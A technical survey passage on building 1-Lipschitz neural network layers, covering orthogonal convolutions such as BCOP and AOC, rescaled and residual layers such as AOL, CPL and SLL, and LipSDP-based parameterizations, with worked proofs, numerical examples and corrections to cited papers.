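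Li and colleagues call their counterexample "fairly uninteresting" because it multiplies the usual blocks in the opposite order. A 2×2 BCOP layer applies its horizontal block before its vertical block. The counterexample applies a vertical block with projector [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and then a horizontal block with projector ½[[1, −1], [−1, 1]]. (The paper mistakenly swaps these two projectors.) Two consecutive BCOP layers can reproduce the counterexample.

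*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* states that a single 3×3 BCOP kernel can also represent the counterexample. This holds if the projectors can have any rank, because two of the four blocks can then act as the identity, but it fails for the published algorithm with two channels. Half-rank projectors always give a 3×3 kernel a total vertical shift of 2, while the counterexample has a total of 1, or 3 if it sits one row lower in the 3×3 grid. Doubling the channels solves this too. One appendix also states that 3×3 kernels cover every 2×2 convolution that BCOP misses, but as another appendix correctly states, one example does not prove this.

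Li and colleagues left open whether products of blocks in every order would cover all orthogonal kernels on images. Su and colleagues cite an older result from filter bank theory that some multidimensional paraunitary matrices cannot be factored. This suggests that using every order is not enough in general, but it does not settle the question for a particular small kernel size.

Su and colleagues' layer, SC-Fac (separable complete factorization), uses the same blocks but puts all those for one direction before all those for the other, whereas BCOP alternates. The abstract describes a parameterization of "any orthogonal convolution layer", but the theorem behind it covers only one-dimensional convolutions. For images, Su and colleagues claim completeness only for separable kernels, which are the block convolution of a purely vertical and a purely horizontal orthogonal kernel. The order of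 the two directions matters even for these kernels. For 2×2 kernels, SC-Fac and BCOP with unrestricted ranks produce the same set if they apply the directions in the same order, since H can move past a block by changing its projector from P to HPHᵀ. Li and colleagues' counterexample is separable but needs the other order.

ECO, which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2022, does not keep the kernel small. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme* (2025) groups it with BCOP and SC-Fac as a method that constructs kernels explicitly, but lists its equivalent kernel size as the full width and height of the image. ECO therefore does not solve the problem of determining which kernels of a chosen small size are orthogonal, which that paper lists as open.

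The missing kernels may make little difference in practice. In 2021, Su and colleagues trained one plain CIFAR-10 architecture with three kinds of orthogonal convolution. Certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255 was 58.7% with SC-Fac, 58.8% with BCOP and 59.0% with Cayley layers, although the three cover quite different sets of convolutions. The networks were shallow, and each figure is the best of five runs.

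### Building the stride into the kernel

Adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC) avoids the extra channels of invertible downsampling by combining BCOP with a kernel whose reshaped matrix is orthogonal. Such a kernel gives an orthogonal convolution when its size equals the stride, because the patches then do not overlap, but not in general.

On its own this allows a 2×2 kernel with stride 2, but not a 3×3 one. AOC therefore merges two kernels,

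K_AOC = K_reshaped ⊛ K_BCOP,

where the BCOP kernel has size k + 1 − s and stride 1, and the reshaped kernel has size s and stride s. The merged kernel has size (k + 1 − s) + s − 1 = k, and the network applies it in one step with stride s.

The BCOP kernel has to come before the strided kernel. Otherwise, it would act on the reduced image, where neighboring positions are s pixels apart in the original. For example, a 2×2 kernel applied after a 2×2 kernel with stride 2 would cover 4×4 original pixels instead of 3×3.

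The number of channels c between the two kernels also matters, because the product of a matrix with orthonormal rows and one with orthonormal columns generally has neither property. For a layer with c_in input channels and c_out output channels, both factors have orthonormal rows, or both have orthonormal columns, if c lies between c_in and c_out/s². AOC sets c to the larger of c_in and c_out/s², rounded down if necessary, to keep as much freedom as possible.

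For a 3×3 layer from 64 to 128 channels with stride 2, c can be anything from 32 to 64, and AOC uses 64. A 2×2 BCOP kernel maps 64 channels to 64, and a stride-2 kernel reshaped from a 128×256 matrix then maps each 2×2 patch to 128 channels. Both have orthonormal rows. With c = 128, the BCOP kernel would map 64 channels to 128 and have orthonormal columns. The strided kernel could then discard part of the BCOP kernel's output, and the merged layer would generally not be orthogonal.

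Some layers need only one of the two kernels. With stride 1, AOC reduces to BCOP, and when the kernel size equals the stride, it reduces to the reshaped matrix. A BCOP kernel with at least as many input channels as output channels can also be used directly with a stride, because its matrix has orthonormal rows and the stride only removes some of them. The main text of *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme* reverses the inequality in this condition, but the appendix states it correctly.

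### Groups, dilation and transposed convolution

Since AOC produces an explicit kernel, it also supports other common variants of convolution.

**Groups.** AOC builds a separate, smaller kernel for each group of channels and can orthogonalize all of them in parallel. It needs at least two channels per group, because with one channel the projectors' rank, which is half the channel count rounded down, is zero. The kernel can then only shift the image by a fixed amount.

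**Dilation.** An orthogonal kernel stays orthogonal under dilation, so AOC needs no special construction for it. When the kernel's entries are d pixels apart, the layer in effect splits the image into d² interleaved smaller images and applies the undilated kernel to each.

A **transposed convolution** multiplies by the transpose of a convolution's matrix. Image generators and segmentation networks use it with a stride to increase resolution. Transposing turns orthonormal rows into orthonormal columns, so the transpose of the 64-to-128-channel layer above doubles an image's width and height and preserves its norm. If c_out = s² · c_in, the matrix is square and the transposed layer inverts the original, which is useful in normalizing flows. Layers that imitate stride by rearranging pixels cannot use the standard transposed convolution in this way.

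AOC's code uses the PyTorch framework, which does not offer circular padding for transposed convolutions. Without it, cropping the enlarged image to its usual size can discard part of the signal at the borders. The layer still cannot increase the signal's norm, but it is no longer exactly orthogonal.

### Orthogonium

Boissin and colleagues distribute AOC as the default convolution in Orthogonium. The library also includes Adaptive-SOC, norm-bounded layers such as AOL and SLL, and activations and residual connections that keep a whole network 1-Lipschitz. Users can switch layer types by changing a line of code, and a separate module contains the original versions for comparison.

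Orthogonium builds kernels much faster than Li and colleagues' code, which computed block convolutions in nested loops. It computes each one with a single call to the standard convolution routine, treating one of the kernels as a batch of images. Because block convolution is associative, Orthogonium can also merge pairs of blocks in parallel, so eight blocks take three rounds instead of seven successive merges. According to *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme*, these changes cut the extra training time to about an eighth of BCOP's in realistic settings, and a large ImageNet network was then 13% slower to train than one with ordinary convolutions.

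The choice of orthogonalization method inside AOC made less difference. Replacing Björck iteration with Cholesky decomposition made training faster but lowered accuracy, and the two methods performed about equally for the same computing time. The matrix exponential did worse because most of AOC's matrices are rectangular and the code had to pad them to squares.

Boissin and colleagues also test whether the finished layers have the properties proved for them. For 8×8 images, they build the full matrix of a convolution and compute all its singular values, over many combinations of kernel size, stride, groups and dilation. The tolerance ranges from 0.0001 to 0.005, depending on the method. Separate tests compute the Jacobians of activations, and one of these showed that the original HouseHolder activation, a relative of MaxMin that reflects part of its input, lacked a factor of 1/√2 and could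 stretch distances by up to √2.

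## One matrix inequality behind rescaled and residual layers

A layer that only has to avoid stretching distances needs less machinery than an exactly orthogonal one. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, derived several such layers from one condition. Take any weight matrix W and a diagonal matrix T with positive entries T₁, T₂, and so on. If

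T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalues,

then both of the following layers are 1-Lipschitz:

- the linear layer g(x) = W T^(−1/2) x + b, which divides column i of W by √Tᵢ;
- the residual layer h(x) = x − 2W T⁻¹ σ(Wᵀx + b), where σ is an activation such as ReLU.

The condition is equivalent to ‖Wv‖² ≤ vᵀTv for every vector v. Finding the best T for a given W is a semidefinite program, which general solvers handle too slowly for large networks. Araujo and colleagues avoid the solver by using formulas for T that satisfy the condition for any W, and each formula gives a different layer.

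### Why both layers are 1-Lipschitz

The linear case takes one line. For any vector u, let v = T^(−1/2)u. Then

‖W T^(−1/2) u‖² = ‖Wv‖² ≤ vᵀTv = ‖u‖².

The residual case also needs an assumption about σ. It must act on each number separately and be slope-restricted to [0, 1], which means that

0 ≤ (σ(a) − σ(b)) / (a − b) ≤ 1 for all a ≠ b.

In other words, σ never decreases and never rises faster than its input. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid all qualify.

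Now take two inputs x and y, and let d = x − y. The inputs to σ differ by v = Wᵀd, and its outputs differ by some vector s. Because of the slope restriction, each sᵢ lies between 0 and vᵢ, so sᵢ(vᵢ − sᵢ) ≥ 0. Expanding the square gives

‖h(x) − h(y)‖² = ‖d‖² − 4vᵀT⁻¹s + 4‖W T⁻¹s‖².

By the condition, the last term is at most 4sᵀT⁻¹s. Therefore

‖h(x) − h(y)‖² ≤ ‖d‖² − 4 Σ sᵢ(vᵢ − sᵢ)/Tᵢ ≤ ‖d‖².

Only the residual proof requires T to be diagonal, so the linear layer could use T = WᵀW, which gives W(WᵀW)^(−1/2), the exactly orthogonal layer LOT. A diagonal T avoids the inverse square root of a full matrix, but the resulting layer is generally not orthogonal.

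In the residual layer, a non-diagonal T can break the guarantee. One example is W = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] with T = WᵀW and ReLU. At inputs where only the first hidden unit is active, the layer maps a small input change ε(1, 0) to an output change ε(−1, 2), which is √5 times as long.

### Spectral normalization and orthogonal weights

The simplest choice is T = ‖W‖²I, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. It satisfies the condition because ‖Wv‖ ≤ ‖W‖·‖v‖. The linear layer is then W/‖W‖, which is spectral normalization. According to *Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions* (2022), Miyato and colleagues introduced this method for dense layers in 2018, and Ryu and colleagues extended it to convolutions in 2019.

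Spectral normalization divides every singular value by the largest. If W has singular values 5 and 1, the normalized layer has 1 and 0.2, so it still scales some directions five times as much as others.

For weights with orthonormal columns, WᵀW = I, so T = I satisfies the condition with equality. The linear layer is W itself, and the residual layer is

h(x) = x − 2Wσ(Wᵀx + b).

Araujo and colleagues point out that this second layer is also 1-Lipschitz but did not train it. With ReLU it preserves gradient norms, even though ReLU alone does not. Its Jacobian is I − 2Σwᵢwᵢᵀ, where the sum runs over the columns wᵢ of W whose units are active. This matrix reverses those columns and leaves every vector perpendicular to them unchanged, so it is a reflection.

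MaxMin is a layer of this kind, with W equal to the single column (−1, 1)/√2 and b equal to zero. The unit is active when the second channel is larger than the first, and the reflection then swaps them. Residual layers with ReLU can therefore sort channels. In *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025), Murari and colleagues use this construction to prove that networks of such layers can exactly represent every piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

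### AOL

Spectral normalization needs the largest singular value, which usually takes an iterative method to find. The almost-orthogonal Lipschitz layer (AOL), which Prach and Lampert (2022) introduced in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, replaces it with a sum. Let G = WᵀW. Its entry Gᵢⱼ is the inner product of columns i and j of W, so G is diagonal exactly when the columns are orthogonal. AOL uses the linear layer with

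Tᵢ = Σⱼ |Gᵢⱼ|.

To prove that this T satisfies the condition, start from 2|vᵢ||vⱼ| ≤ vᵢ² + vⱼ². For any vector v,

vᵀGv ≤ Σ |Gᵢⱼ||vᵢ||vⱼ| ≤ Σ |Gᵢⱼ|(vᵢ² + vⱼ²)/2 = Σ Tᵢvᵢ²,

where the first two sums run over all pairs i and j, and the last step uses the symmetry of G. If a column of W is zero, its Tᵢ is zero too, and the layer multiplies that column by zero instead of dividing.

Take W = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. Then

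G = [[1, 1], [1, 2]],

with row sums 2 and 3. Dividing the columns of W by √2 and √3 gives

[[0.707, 0.577], [0, 0.577]].

Its squared singular values are 1 and 1/6, so the norm is exactly 1 and AOL has not shrunk the layer more than necessary.

The second example has three columns of length 1, and each pair has an inner product of −0.4. The absolute values in each row of G sum to 1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.8. The eigenvalues of G are 1.4, 1.4 and 0.2, so the rescaled layer has norm √(1.4/1.8), or about 0.88. AOL therefore shrinks the layer about 12% more than the 1-Lipschitz property requires.

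| Example | Singular values with AOL | Singular values with spectral normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Two columns | 1, 0.41 | 1, 0.38 |
| Three columns | 0.88, 0.88, 0.33 | 1, 1, 0.38 |

The signs of the inner products explain the difference. If G has no negative entries, both inequalities in the proof become equalities for v = (1, 1, …, 1), and the norm is exactly 1. With two nonzero columns, flipping the sign of one column can always make G non-negative without changing the singular values. In the second example, no choice of sign flips makes all three inner products positive. Cancellation between positive and negative terms lowers the true norm, but AOL does not account for this because it sums absolute values.

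Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, criticize AOL for this slack and argue that it can weaken robustness guarantees. Their spectral rescaling reduces it by applying the same row sums to a power of G:

Tᵢ = (Σⱼ |(Gᵖ)ᵢⱼ|)^(1/p).

This is valid because AOL's bound also holds for Gᵖ, and taking p-th roots preserves the matrix inequality. The rescaling is AOL when p = 1 and generally approaches spectral normalization as p grows. In the three-column example, the norm rises from 0.88 for p = 1 to 0.93 for p = 2, 0.96 for p = 4 and 0.98 for p = 8. Repeated squaring makes high powers quick to compute. Boissin and colleagues include a multi-step version of AOL based on this idea in Orthogonium.

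A larger p is not better in every respect. In the two-column example, AOL already has norm 1, and moving towards spectral normalization only lowers the smaller singular value from 0.41 to 0.38.

### AOL for convolutions

The full matrix of a convolution is too large for this computation, but its columns repeat. All columns that belong to the same input channel are shifted copies of one another, so their inner products depend only on the two channels and the shift between them. For input channels d and e and a shift t, the inner product is

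R(d, e, t) = Σ K(p, c, d) · K(p + t, c, e),

where the sum runs over kernel positions p and output channels c, and p and t each stand for a pair of coordinates. AOL then needs only one number per input channel,

T_d = Σ |R(d, e, t)|,

summed over all channels e and shifts t. It divides all weights for input channel d by √T_d. A 3×3 kernel overlaps its shifted copies in only 25 positions, so the cost does not depend on image size. After training, a network can store the divided weights and apply them like any other kernel.

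AOL corrects the kernel [1/√2, 1/√2], the earlier example of a layer that stretches a constant signal. The kernel's inner product with itself is 1, and its inner product with a copy shifted by one pixel is 1/2 in each direction. These three values add up to T = 2, so AOL rescales the kernel to [1/2, 1/2], which leaves a constant signal unchanged. The kernel [1, 0], which Tsuzuku and colleagues' rule shrinks unnecessarily, has T = 1, so AOL does not change it.

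Cropping a layer's output at the image border can remove terms that would otherwise cancel in an inner product, which could increase its absolute value. Prach and Lampert therefore prove the bound for an image with enough padding that every inner product is complete. Other kinds of fixed padding amount to cropping the output of this fully padded layer, which cannot increase the output's norm. Prach and Lampert note that a very similar proof covers circular padding.

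### Why AOL layers become nearly orthogonal

AOL does not force the columns to be orthogonal, but it penalizes overlap. After rescaling, column i has the squared length

Gᵢᵢ / (Gᵢᵢ + Σ |Gᵢⱼ|), where the sum runs over j ≠ i.

This is 1 if the column is orthogonal to all the others and less than 1 otherwise. In the three-column example it is 1/1.8, so each column shrinks from length 1 to about 0.75. Making the weights larger does not prevent this shrinkage, because T grows in proportion and the final layer stays the same.

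Prach and Lampert train with a loss that rewards large margins. They argue that training favors orthogonal columns because shorter columns reduce the range of the network's outputs, which makes large margins harder to reach.

They tested this by computing JᵀJ for trained layers, where J is the layer's Jacobian. JᵀJ is the identity when the layer is orthogonal. In a 3×3 convolution with 192 channels on 8×8 images, most of the plotted diagonal entries were close to 1 and most of the plotted off-diagonal entries were very close to 0. Away from the borders, each diagonal entry equals the squared column length above, so a value of 0.95 means that the column's overlaps add up to 5% of T.

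In a second network, a layer with 32 channels on 32×32 images gave a similar result, although a few pairs of columns were clearly not orthogonal. An ordinary convolution in the same position had many more nonzero entries.

Prach and Lampert initialize size-preserving layers to the identity and the others to random orthogonal columns, so the networks started out orthogonal. These measurements therefore show only that the layers stayed close to orthogonal during training. This is consistent with the argument, but it is weaker evidence than if the layers had started far from orthogonal and moved toward it.

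The argument also works less well for a layer with fewer outputs than inputs, whose nonzero columns cannot all be orthogonal. AOL may shrink such a layer even when its rows are orthonormal. For example, a matrix with two orthonormal rows that are both perpendicular to (1, 1, 1) has 2/3 on the diagonal of G and −1/3 everywhere else. Each Tᵢ is 4/3, so AOL reduces both singular values from 1 to 0.87. Rescaling the rows instead would leave this matrix unchanged.

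Araujo and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of AOL's near-orthogonality. They prove that, among all diagonal T with each Tᵢ at least the corresponding absolute row sum of G, AOL's choice brings the rescaled matrix T^(−1/2)GT^(−1/2) closest to the identity, measured by either the trace or the Frobenius norm. The trace distance is Σ(1 − Gᵢᵢ/Tᵢ), which is smallest when every Tᵢ is as small as possible.

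The proof for the Frobenius norm has an error. It relies on every squared entry of the difference growing with T, but the off-diagonal ones shrink. The result is still correct. The rescaled matrix M has eigenvalues between 0 and 1, so M − M² has no negative eigenvalues and therefore no negative diagonal entries. The growth on the diagonal therefore at least makes up for the shrinking elsewhere.

The theorem compares different choices of T for a fixed W, so it does not explain how training changes W. The original condition allows a better choice than AOL's. In the three-column example, T = 1.4·I satisfies the condition and reduces the trace distance from 1.33 to 0.86.

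### CPL and convex potentials

The convex potential layer (CPL) came from the study of differential equations. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, treat a residual network as a series of small steps along a path

dx/dt = −∇f(x) + Ax,

where f is a convex function, called the potential, and A is a skew-symmetric matrix. Two points that follow this equation never move apart. The convex part can only bring them closer, because ∇f(x) − ∇f(z) never points against x − z. The skew-symmetric part keeps their distance the same.

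But a network takes finite steps, which may not preserve this property. The simplest step for the skew-symmetric part, x + Ax, increases distances. Meunier and colleagues show that a midpoint step gives the Cayley transform and that the exact solution gives the matrix exponential, the basis of SOC. CPL uses the convex part instead.

Suppose the gradient of f is L-Lipschitz. Let d be the difference between two points and g the difference between their gradients. A standard result for convex functions states that ‖g‖² ≤ L·dᵀg. After a step of size k,

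‖d − kg‖² = ‖d‖² − 2k·dᵀg + k²‖g‖² ≤ ‖d‖² − k(2/L − k)‖g‖².

The step is therefore 1-Lipschitz if k is at most 2/L. Meunier and colleagues choose a potential with gradient Wσ(Wᵀx + b), for which L is at most ‖W‖², and take the largest step this bound allows:

h(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wσ(Wᵀx + b).

CPL is Araujo and colleagues' residual layer with T = ‖W‖²I, which makes it the residual counterpart of spectral normalization. In a convolutional network, Wᵀ is a convolution and W is the corresponding transposed convolution. Meunier and colleagues estimate ‖W‖ by power iteration, and the error in this estimate affects certificates.

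With one input, one positive weight, no bias and ReLU, the weight cancels and the layer becomes

h(x) = x − 2·max(x, 0) = −|x|.

The potential is flat for negative x, so negative values don't move. For positive x, following the equation exactly would move the point towards zero. A step of half the maximum size would send every positive x to zero, losing its original value. The full step overshoots to −x, giving a slope of −1. With several inputs and one hidden unit, the layer similarly reflects half of the space onto the other half. Meunier and colleagues note that this is equivalent to the HouseHolder activation.

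With more hidden units, the residual connection does not always protect the gradient. If only unit i is active, the layer multiplies changes in the direction of column wᵢ by

1 − 2‖wᵢ‖²/Tᵢ.

This is close to 1 when the column is short compared with √Tᵢ, zero when ‖wᵢ‖² = Tᵢ/2, and −1 when ‖wᵢ‖² = Tᵢ. When it is zero, the layer erases that direction. Araujo and colleagues expect the residual structure to prevent vanishing gradients, but the inequality alone does not guarantee this.

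If σ is the identity, each step multiplies the input by a symmetric matrix of norm at most 1. In n dimensions, 2n + 1 such steps are enough to produce any linear map of norm at most 1. Meunier and colleagues also doubted how much their layers could express, and wrongly state that some of these maps are not products of such matrices at any depth. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition UDVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and D is diagonal. If the matrix has norm at most 1, D is itself an allowed step. U and Vᵀ are each products of at most n reflections, which are also allowed steps.

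### SLL and its extra weights

Araujo and colleagues' own layer, the SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), is the residual layer with a more flexible version of AOL's row sums. It adds a trainable positive number qᵢ for each hidden unit and sets

Tᵢ = Σⱼ |Gᵢⱼ| · qⱼ/qᵢ.

With every q equal to 1, this is AOL's T. The condition follows from the Gershgorin circle theorem, which bounds eigenvalues by row sums. It can also be proved by replacing the first inequality in the AOL proof with 2|vᵢ||vⱼ| ≤ vᵢ²·qⱼ/qᵢ + vⱼ²·qᵢ/qⱼ and leaving the rest of the argument the same.

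Training can adjust the weights to change which hidden units have the most influence. For W = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and the ratio r = q₂/q₁, the formula gives T₁ = 1 + r and T₂ = 2 + 1/r, so reducing one entry increases the other. The last two columns of this table show the factor by which the layer multiplies a unit's direction when only that unit is active.

| r | T₁ and T₂ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
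| 0.25 | 1.25 and 6 | −0.60 | 0.33 |
| 1 (AOL's T) | 2 and 3 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 1.62 (CPL's T) | 2.62 and 2.62 | 0.24 | −0.53 |

AOL's T erases the first unit's direction when that unit is active alone, and changing r avoids this.

However, the weights cannot make up for AOL ignoring signs. In the three-column example, the largest Tᵢ is at least 1.8 for every choice of q, because 1.8 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of absolute values. CPL uses 1.4 for the same matrix. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) describes CPL as a special case of SLL. This is correct if T can be any diagonal matrix that satisfies the condition, but the formula with q does not always include CPL.

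Araujo and colleagues expected the extra freedom to make networks less conservative. Their experiments compared SLL with published AOL and CPL results, but not with the same network when every q is fixed at 1, so they do not isolate what the weights contribute.

The original SLL code also had an error, which Hu and colleagues discovered. To avoid dividing by zero, it replaced qⱼ/qᵢ with qⱼ/(qᵢ + ε), with ε = 10⁻⁶. This multiplies Tᵢ by qᵢ/(qᵢ + ε), which makes it too small. With one hidden unit, the slope on the active side becomes −(1 + 2ε/q) instead of −1. The error is negligible for q = 1, but for q = 10⁻⁶ the layer stretches distances by a factor of 3.

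One correction writes the weights as exponentials, so they are always positive. Another uses the faulty formula for training but the correct one for evaluation. With these corrections, the certified robust accuracy of the largest CIFAR-10 network at radius 1 fell from 27.3% to about 21%.

A residual layer adds its input to its output, so the two must have the same size. Meunier and colleagues add channels filled with zeros to widen a CPL network and cut off part of the output to narrow it. Boissin and colleagues built a version of SLL around AOC, which can change the resolution and the number of channels, and extended the original SLL to grouped and dilated convolutions.

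### What the inequality leaves out

The residual layer's guarantee depends on the slope restriction, and a 1-Lipschitz activation is not enough. MaxMin does not qualify because each of its outputs depends on two inputs. With MaxMin, W = T = I and no bias, the layer would be x − 2·MaxMin(x), which sends (0, 1) to (−2, 1) and (0.1, 0.9) to (−1.7, 0.7). These outputs are three times as far apart as the inputs. The absolute value function also fails because its slope is −1 for negative inputs, which gives x − 2|x| a slope of 3 there. AOL's linear layer has no such restriction, so Prach and Lampert could use MaxMin after it.

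The residual formula is also quite rigid, since the same W appears on both sides of the activation. Araujo and colleagues give a more general condition for layers of the form

h(x) = Hx + Bσ(Wᵀx + b).

Such a layer is 1-Lipschitz if, for some diagonal matrix Λ with no negative entries, the matrix

[[I − HᵀH, −HᵀB − WΛ], [−BᵀH − ΛWᵀ, 2Λ − BᵀB]]

has no negative eigenvalues. An ordinary residual connection has H = I, which makes the upper left block zero. A symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues can have a zero block on its diagonal only if the blocks beside it are zero too, so B must equal −WΛ. With Λ = 2T⁻¹, this is exactly the residual layer above. To give B more freedom, a layer has to shrink the input it carries forward or drop the residual connection.

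The inequality bounds each layer separately. Suppose one linear layer multiplies two channels by 1 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 1. Each layer has norm 1, but together they shrink everything by a factor of 10, so a certificate based on the separate bounds is ten times smaller than it could be. The inequality also excludes layers that stretch distances individually but not together, such as one that multiplies the channels by 2 and 0.5 followed by one that multiplies them by 0.5 and 2.

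A joint condition on several layers can account for such effects. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* describes LipSDP, a 2019 method that uses the slope restriction to bound the Lipschitz constant of a whole trained network. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) extends Araujo and colleagues' approach to cover residual blocks and groups of layers by factoring the larger matrix inequality block by block.

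## Parameterizations from control theory

Bounding each layer separately ignores how layers interact. Control engineers had long faced a similar problem in systems that mix linear and nonlinear parts. They describe the nonlinear parts with quadratic inequalities that always hold, then combine these into a bound for the whole system. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) applied this approach to trained networks in a method called LipSDP. Later work used LipSDP's condition to construct layers.

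### LipSDP on a small network

Take a network with one hidden layer, y = W₁σ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁, and two inputs that differ by d. The inputs to the activation then differ by v = W₀d, and its outputs differ by some vector s. If σ has slopes between 0 and 1, then sᵢ(vᵢ − sᵢ) ≥ 0 for every hidden unit. LipSDP looks for non-negative numbers λᵢ and the smallest ρ such that

‖W₁s‖² + 2 Σ λᵢsᵢ(vᵢ − sᵢ) ≤ ρ‖d‖² for all vectors d and s.

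The sum is never negative for a real activation, so ‖W₁s‖² ≤ ρ‖d‖² and the network is √ρ-Lipschitz. Both sides are quadratic in d and s, so this is a semidefinite condition. Setting every λᵢ to ‖W₁‖² proves the bound ‖W₁‖·‖W₀‖, so the best choice of the λᵢ never gives a worse bound than this product.

It can be much better. Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LipKernel*, give an example with one input, two hidden units and one output, where W₀ is the column (−1, −1) and W₁ is the row (−1, 1). Each has norm √2, so the product bound is 2. With both λᵢ and ρ equal to 1, the left side of the condition minus the right side is

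(s₂ − s₁)² + 2s₁(−d − s₁) + 2s₂(−d − s₂) − d² = −(d + s₁ + s₂)²,

which is never positive. The network is therefore 1-Lipschitz. Both hidden units receive the same change, so their outputs move in the same direction by at most |d|, and the network returns only the difference. The product bound allows for the two units moving in opposite directions, which cannot happen here.

Pauli, Wang and colleagues use this network, with tanh as the activation, to approximate a cosine between −π/2 and π/2. The fitted network's steepest slope is about 0.93. If both weight matrices had norm at most 1, the magnitudes of the steepest upward and downward slopes of a network this size could add up to at most 1. A symmetric bump would then have slopes of at most 1/2, while the cosine's steepest slope is 1.

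For deeper networks, LipSDP adds up the inequalities for all hidden units. With two hidden layers, the network is γ-Lipschitz if, for some positive diagonal matrices Λ₀ and Λ₁, the matrix

H = [[γI, −W₀ᵀΛ₀, 0, 0], [−Λ₀W₀, 2Λ₀, −W₁ᵀΛ₁, 0], [0, −Λ₁W₁, 2Λ₁, −W₂ᵀ], [0, 0, −W₂, γI]]

has no negative eigenvalues.

Only the versions of LipSDP with diagonal matrices are valid. The original also had a version with extra terms for pairs of hidden units, meant to give even tighter bounds. Those terms are valid only if (sᵢ − sⱼ)((vᵢ − vⱼ) − (sᵢ − sⱼ)) is never negative, but it can be. Suppose the inputs to two ReLU units both rise by 1, one from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The outputs rise by 1 and 0, so the expression equals −1.

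### Why solving it after training scales badly

In tests by Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, a network with 1,000 hidden units took 28 seconds and one with 3,000 took 735 seconds, 26 times as long. They suggest handling convolutions by writing out the full matrix, but a single layer with 64 channels on 32×32 images has 65,536 outputs. They also computed a bound for a network with 500 layers of 100 units in about 12 minutes by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying their bounds, which ignores interactions between pieces.

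In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Xue, Lindemann and colleagues use the zeros in H to replace the large condition with an equivalent set of smaller ones. This speeds up the computation without loosening the bound. But according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), methods based on LipSDP still scale much worse than multiplying norms.

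A cheaper bound, LipLT, comes from Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*. It splits the activation into a straight line of slope 1/2 and a remainder with slopes between −1/2 and 1/2. For one hidden layer, this gives the bound

½‖W₁W₀‖ + ½‖W₁‖·‖W₀‖,

which never exceeds the product of the norms. In the small example W₁W₀ = 0, so LipLT also gives 1. It is generally less accurate than LipSDP but works on much larger networks.

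Enforcing the condition during training is even harder, because the weights change at every step. Earlier methods projected the weights back onto the allowed set or added a penalty that grows near the set's edge. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, report that these methods became a major bottleneck at around 1,000 neurons.

### Building the matrix from its factors

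Wang and Manchester avoid the problem by constructing H so that it always satisfies the condition. Any matrix of the form PPᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, so they parameterize P and obtain the weights from the product. However, to match H, PPᵀ may have nonzero blocks only on the diagonal and directly beside it, and its diagonal blocks for the hidden layers must themselves be diagonal matrices.

To get the first property, they give P nonzero blocks only on the diagonal and directly below it. For hidden layer k these blocks are √2·ΨₖAₖ and −√2·ΨₖBₖ, where Ψₖ is a positive diagonal matrix. The corresponding diagonal block of PPᵀ is

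2Ψₖ(AₖAₖᵀ + BₖBₖᵀ)Ψₖ.

This is diagonal if AₖAₖᵀ + BₖBₖᵀ = I. The Cayley transform for rectangular matrices produces such pairs from unconstrained numbers, because it returns a matrix with orthonormal columns, and the layer uses its top part as Aₖᵀ and the rest as Bₖᵀ. Matching PPᵀ with H then gives Λₖ = Ψₖ² and

Wₖ = 2Ψₖ⁻¹BₖAₖ₋₁ᵀΨₖ₋₁.

The first and last weight matrices have the same form, with constants that depend on γ. (Wang and Manchester's main text has Λₖ = ½Ψₖ², which does not fit the first and last blocks of H, but their appendix uses the correct value.)

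Wang and Manchester also prove the converse, that every network satisfying the LipSDP condition has weights of this form. The parameterization therefore covers every network that LipSDP can certify as γ-Lipschitz, but not every γ-Lipschitz network, because LipSDP cannot certify all of them. The Cayley transform cannot produce the eigenvalue −1, but this does not restrict the parameterization. Replacing Aₖ₋₁ with Aₖ₋₁Q and Bₖ with BₖQ, for any orthogonal Q, leaves Wₖ unchanged, and some choice of Q always avoids this eigenvalue.

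### The Sandwich layer

Each weight matrix Wₖ contains factors from two neighboring layers. Moving Aₖ₋₁ and Ψₖ₋₁ into the previous layer gives a self-contained unit, the Sandwich layer:

h_out = √2·AᵀΨσ(√2·Ψ⁻¹B·h_in + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

In the general single-layer condition of Araujo and colleagues, this is a solution without a residual connection.

The proof that it is 1-Lipschitz takes a few lines. Let d be the change in the input, s the change in the activation's output, and u = BᵀΨs. Since AAᵀ = I − BBᵀ, the squared length of the output change is

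2‖AᵀΨs‖² = 2‖Ψs‖² − 2‖u‖².

The slope restriction, weighted by Ψ², gives ‖Ψs‖² ≤ √2·uᵀd. The squared length is therefore at most

2√2·uᵀd − 2‖u‖² = ‖d‖² − ‖d − √2·u‖² ≤ ‖d‖².

The matrices on either side of the activation can each have norm up to √2. In the hidden layer of the small example, Ψ = I, B is the column (−1, −1)/√2 and A = ½[[1, −1], [−1, 1]]. Both √2·B and √2·Aᵀ have norm √2, but the output changes only by the difference between the two hidden units.

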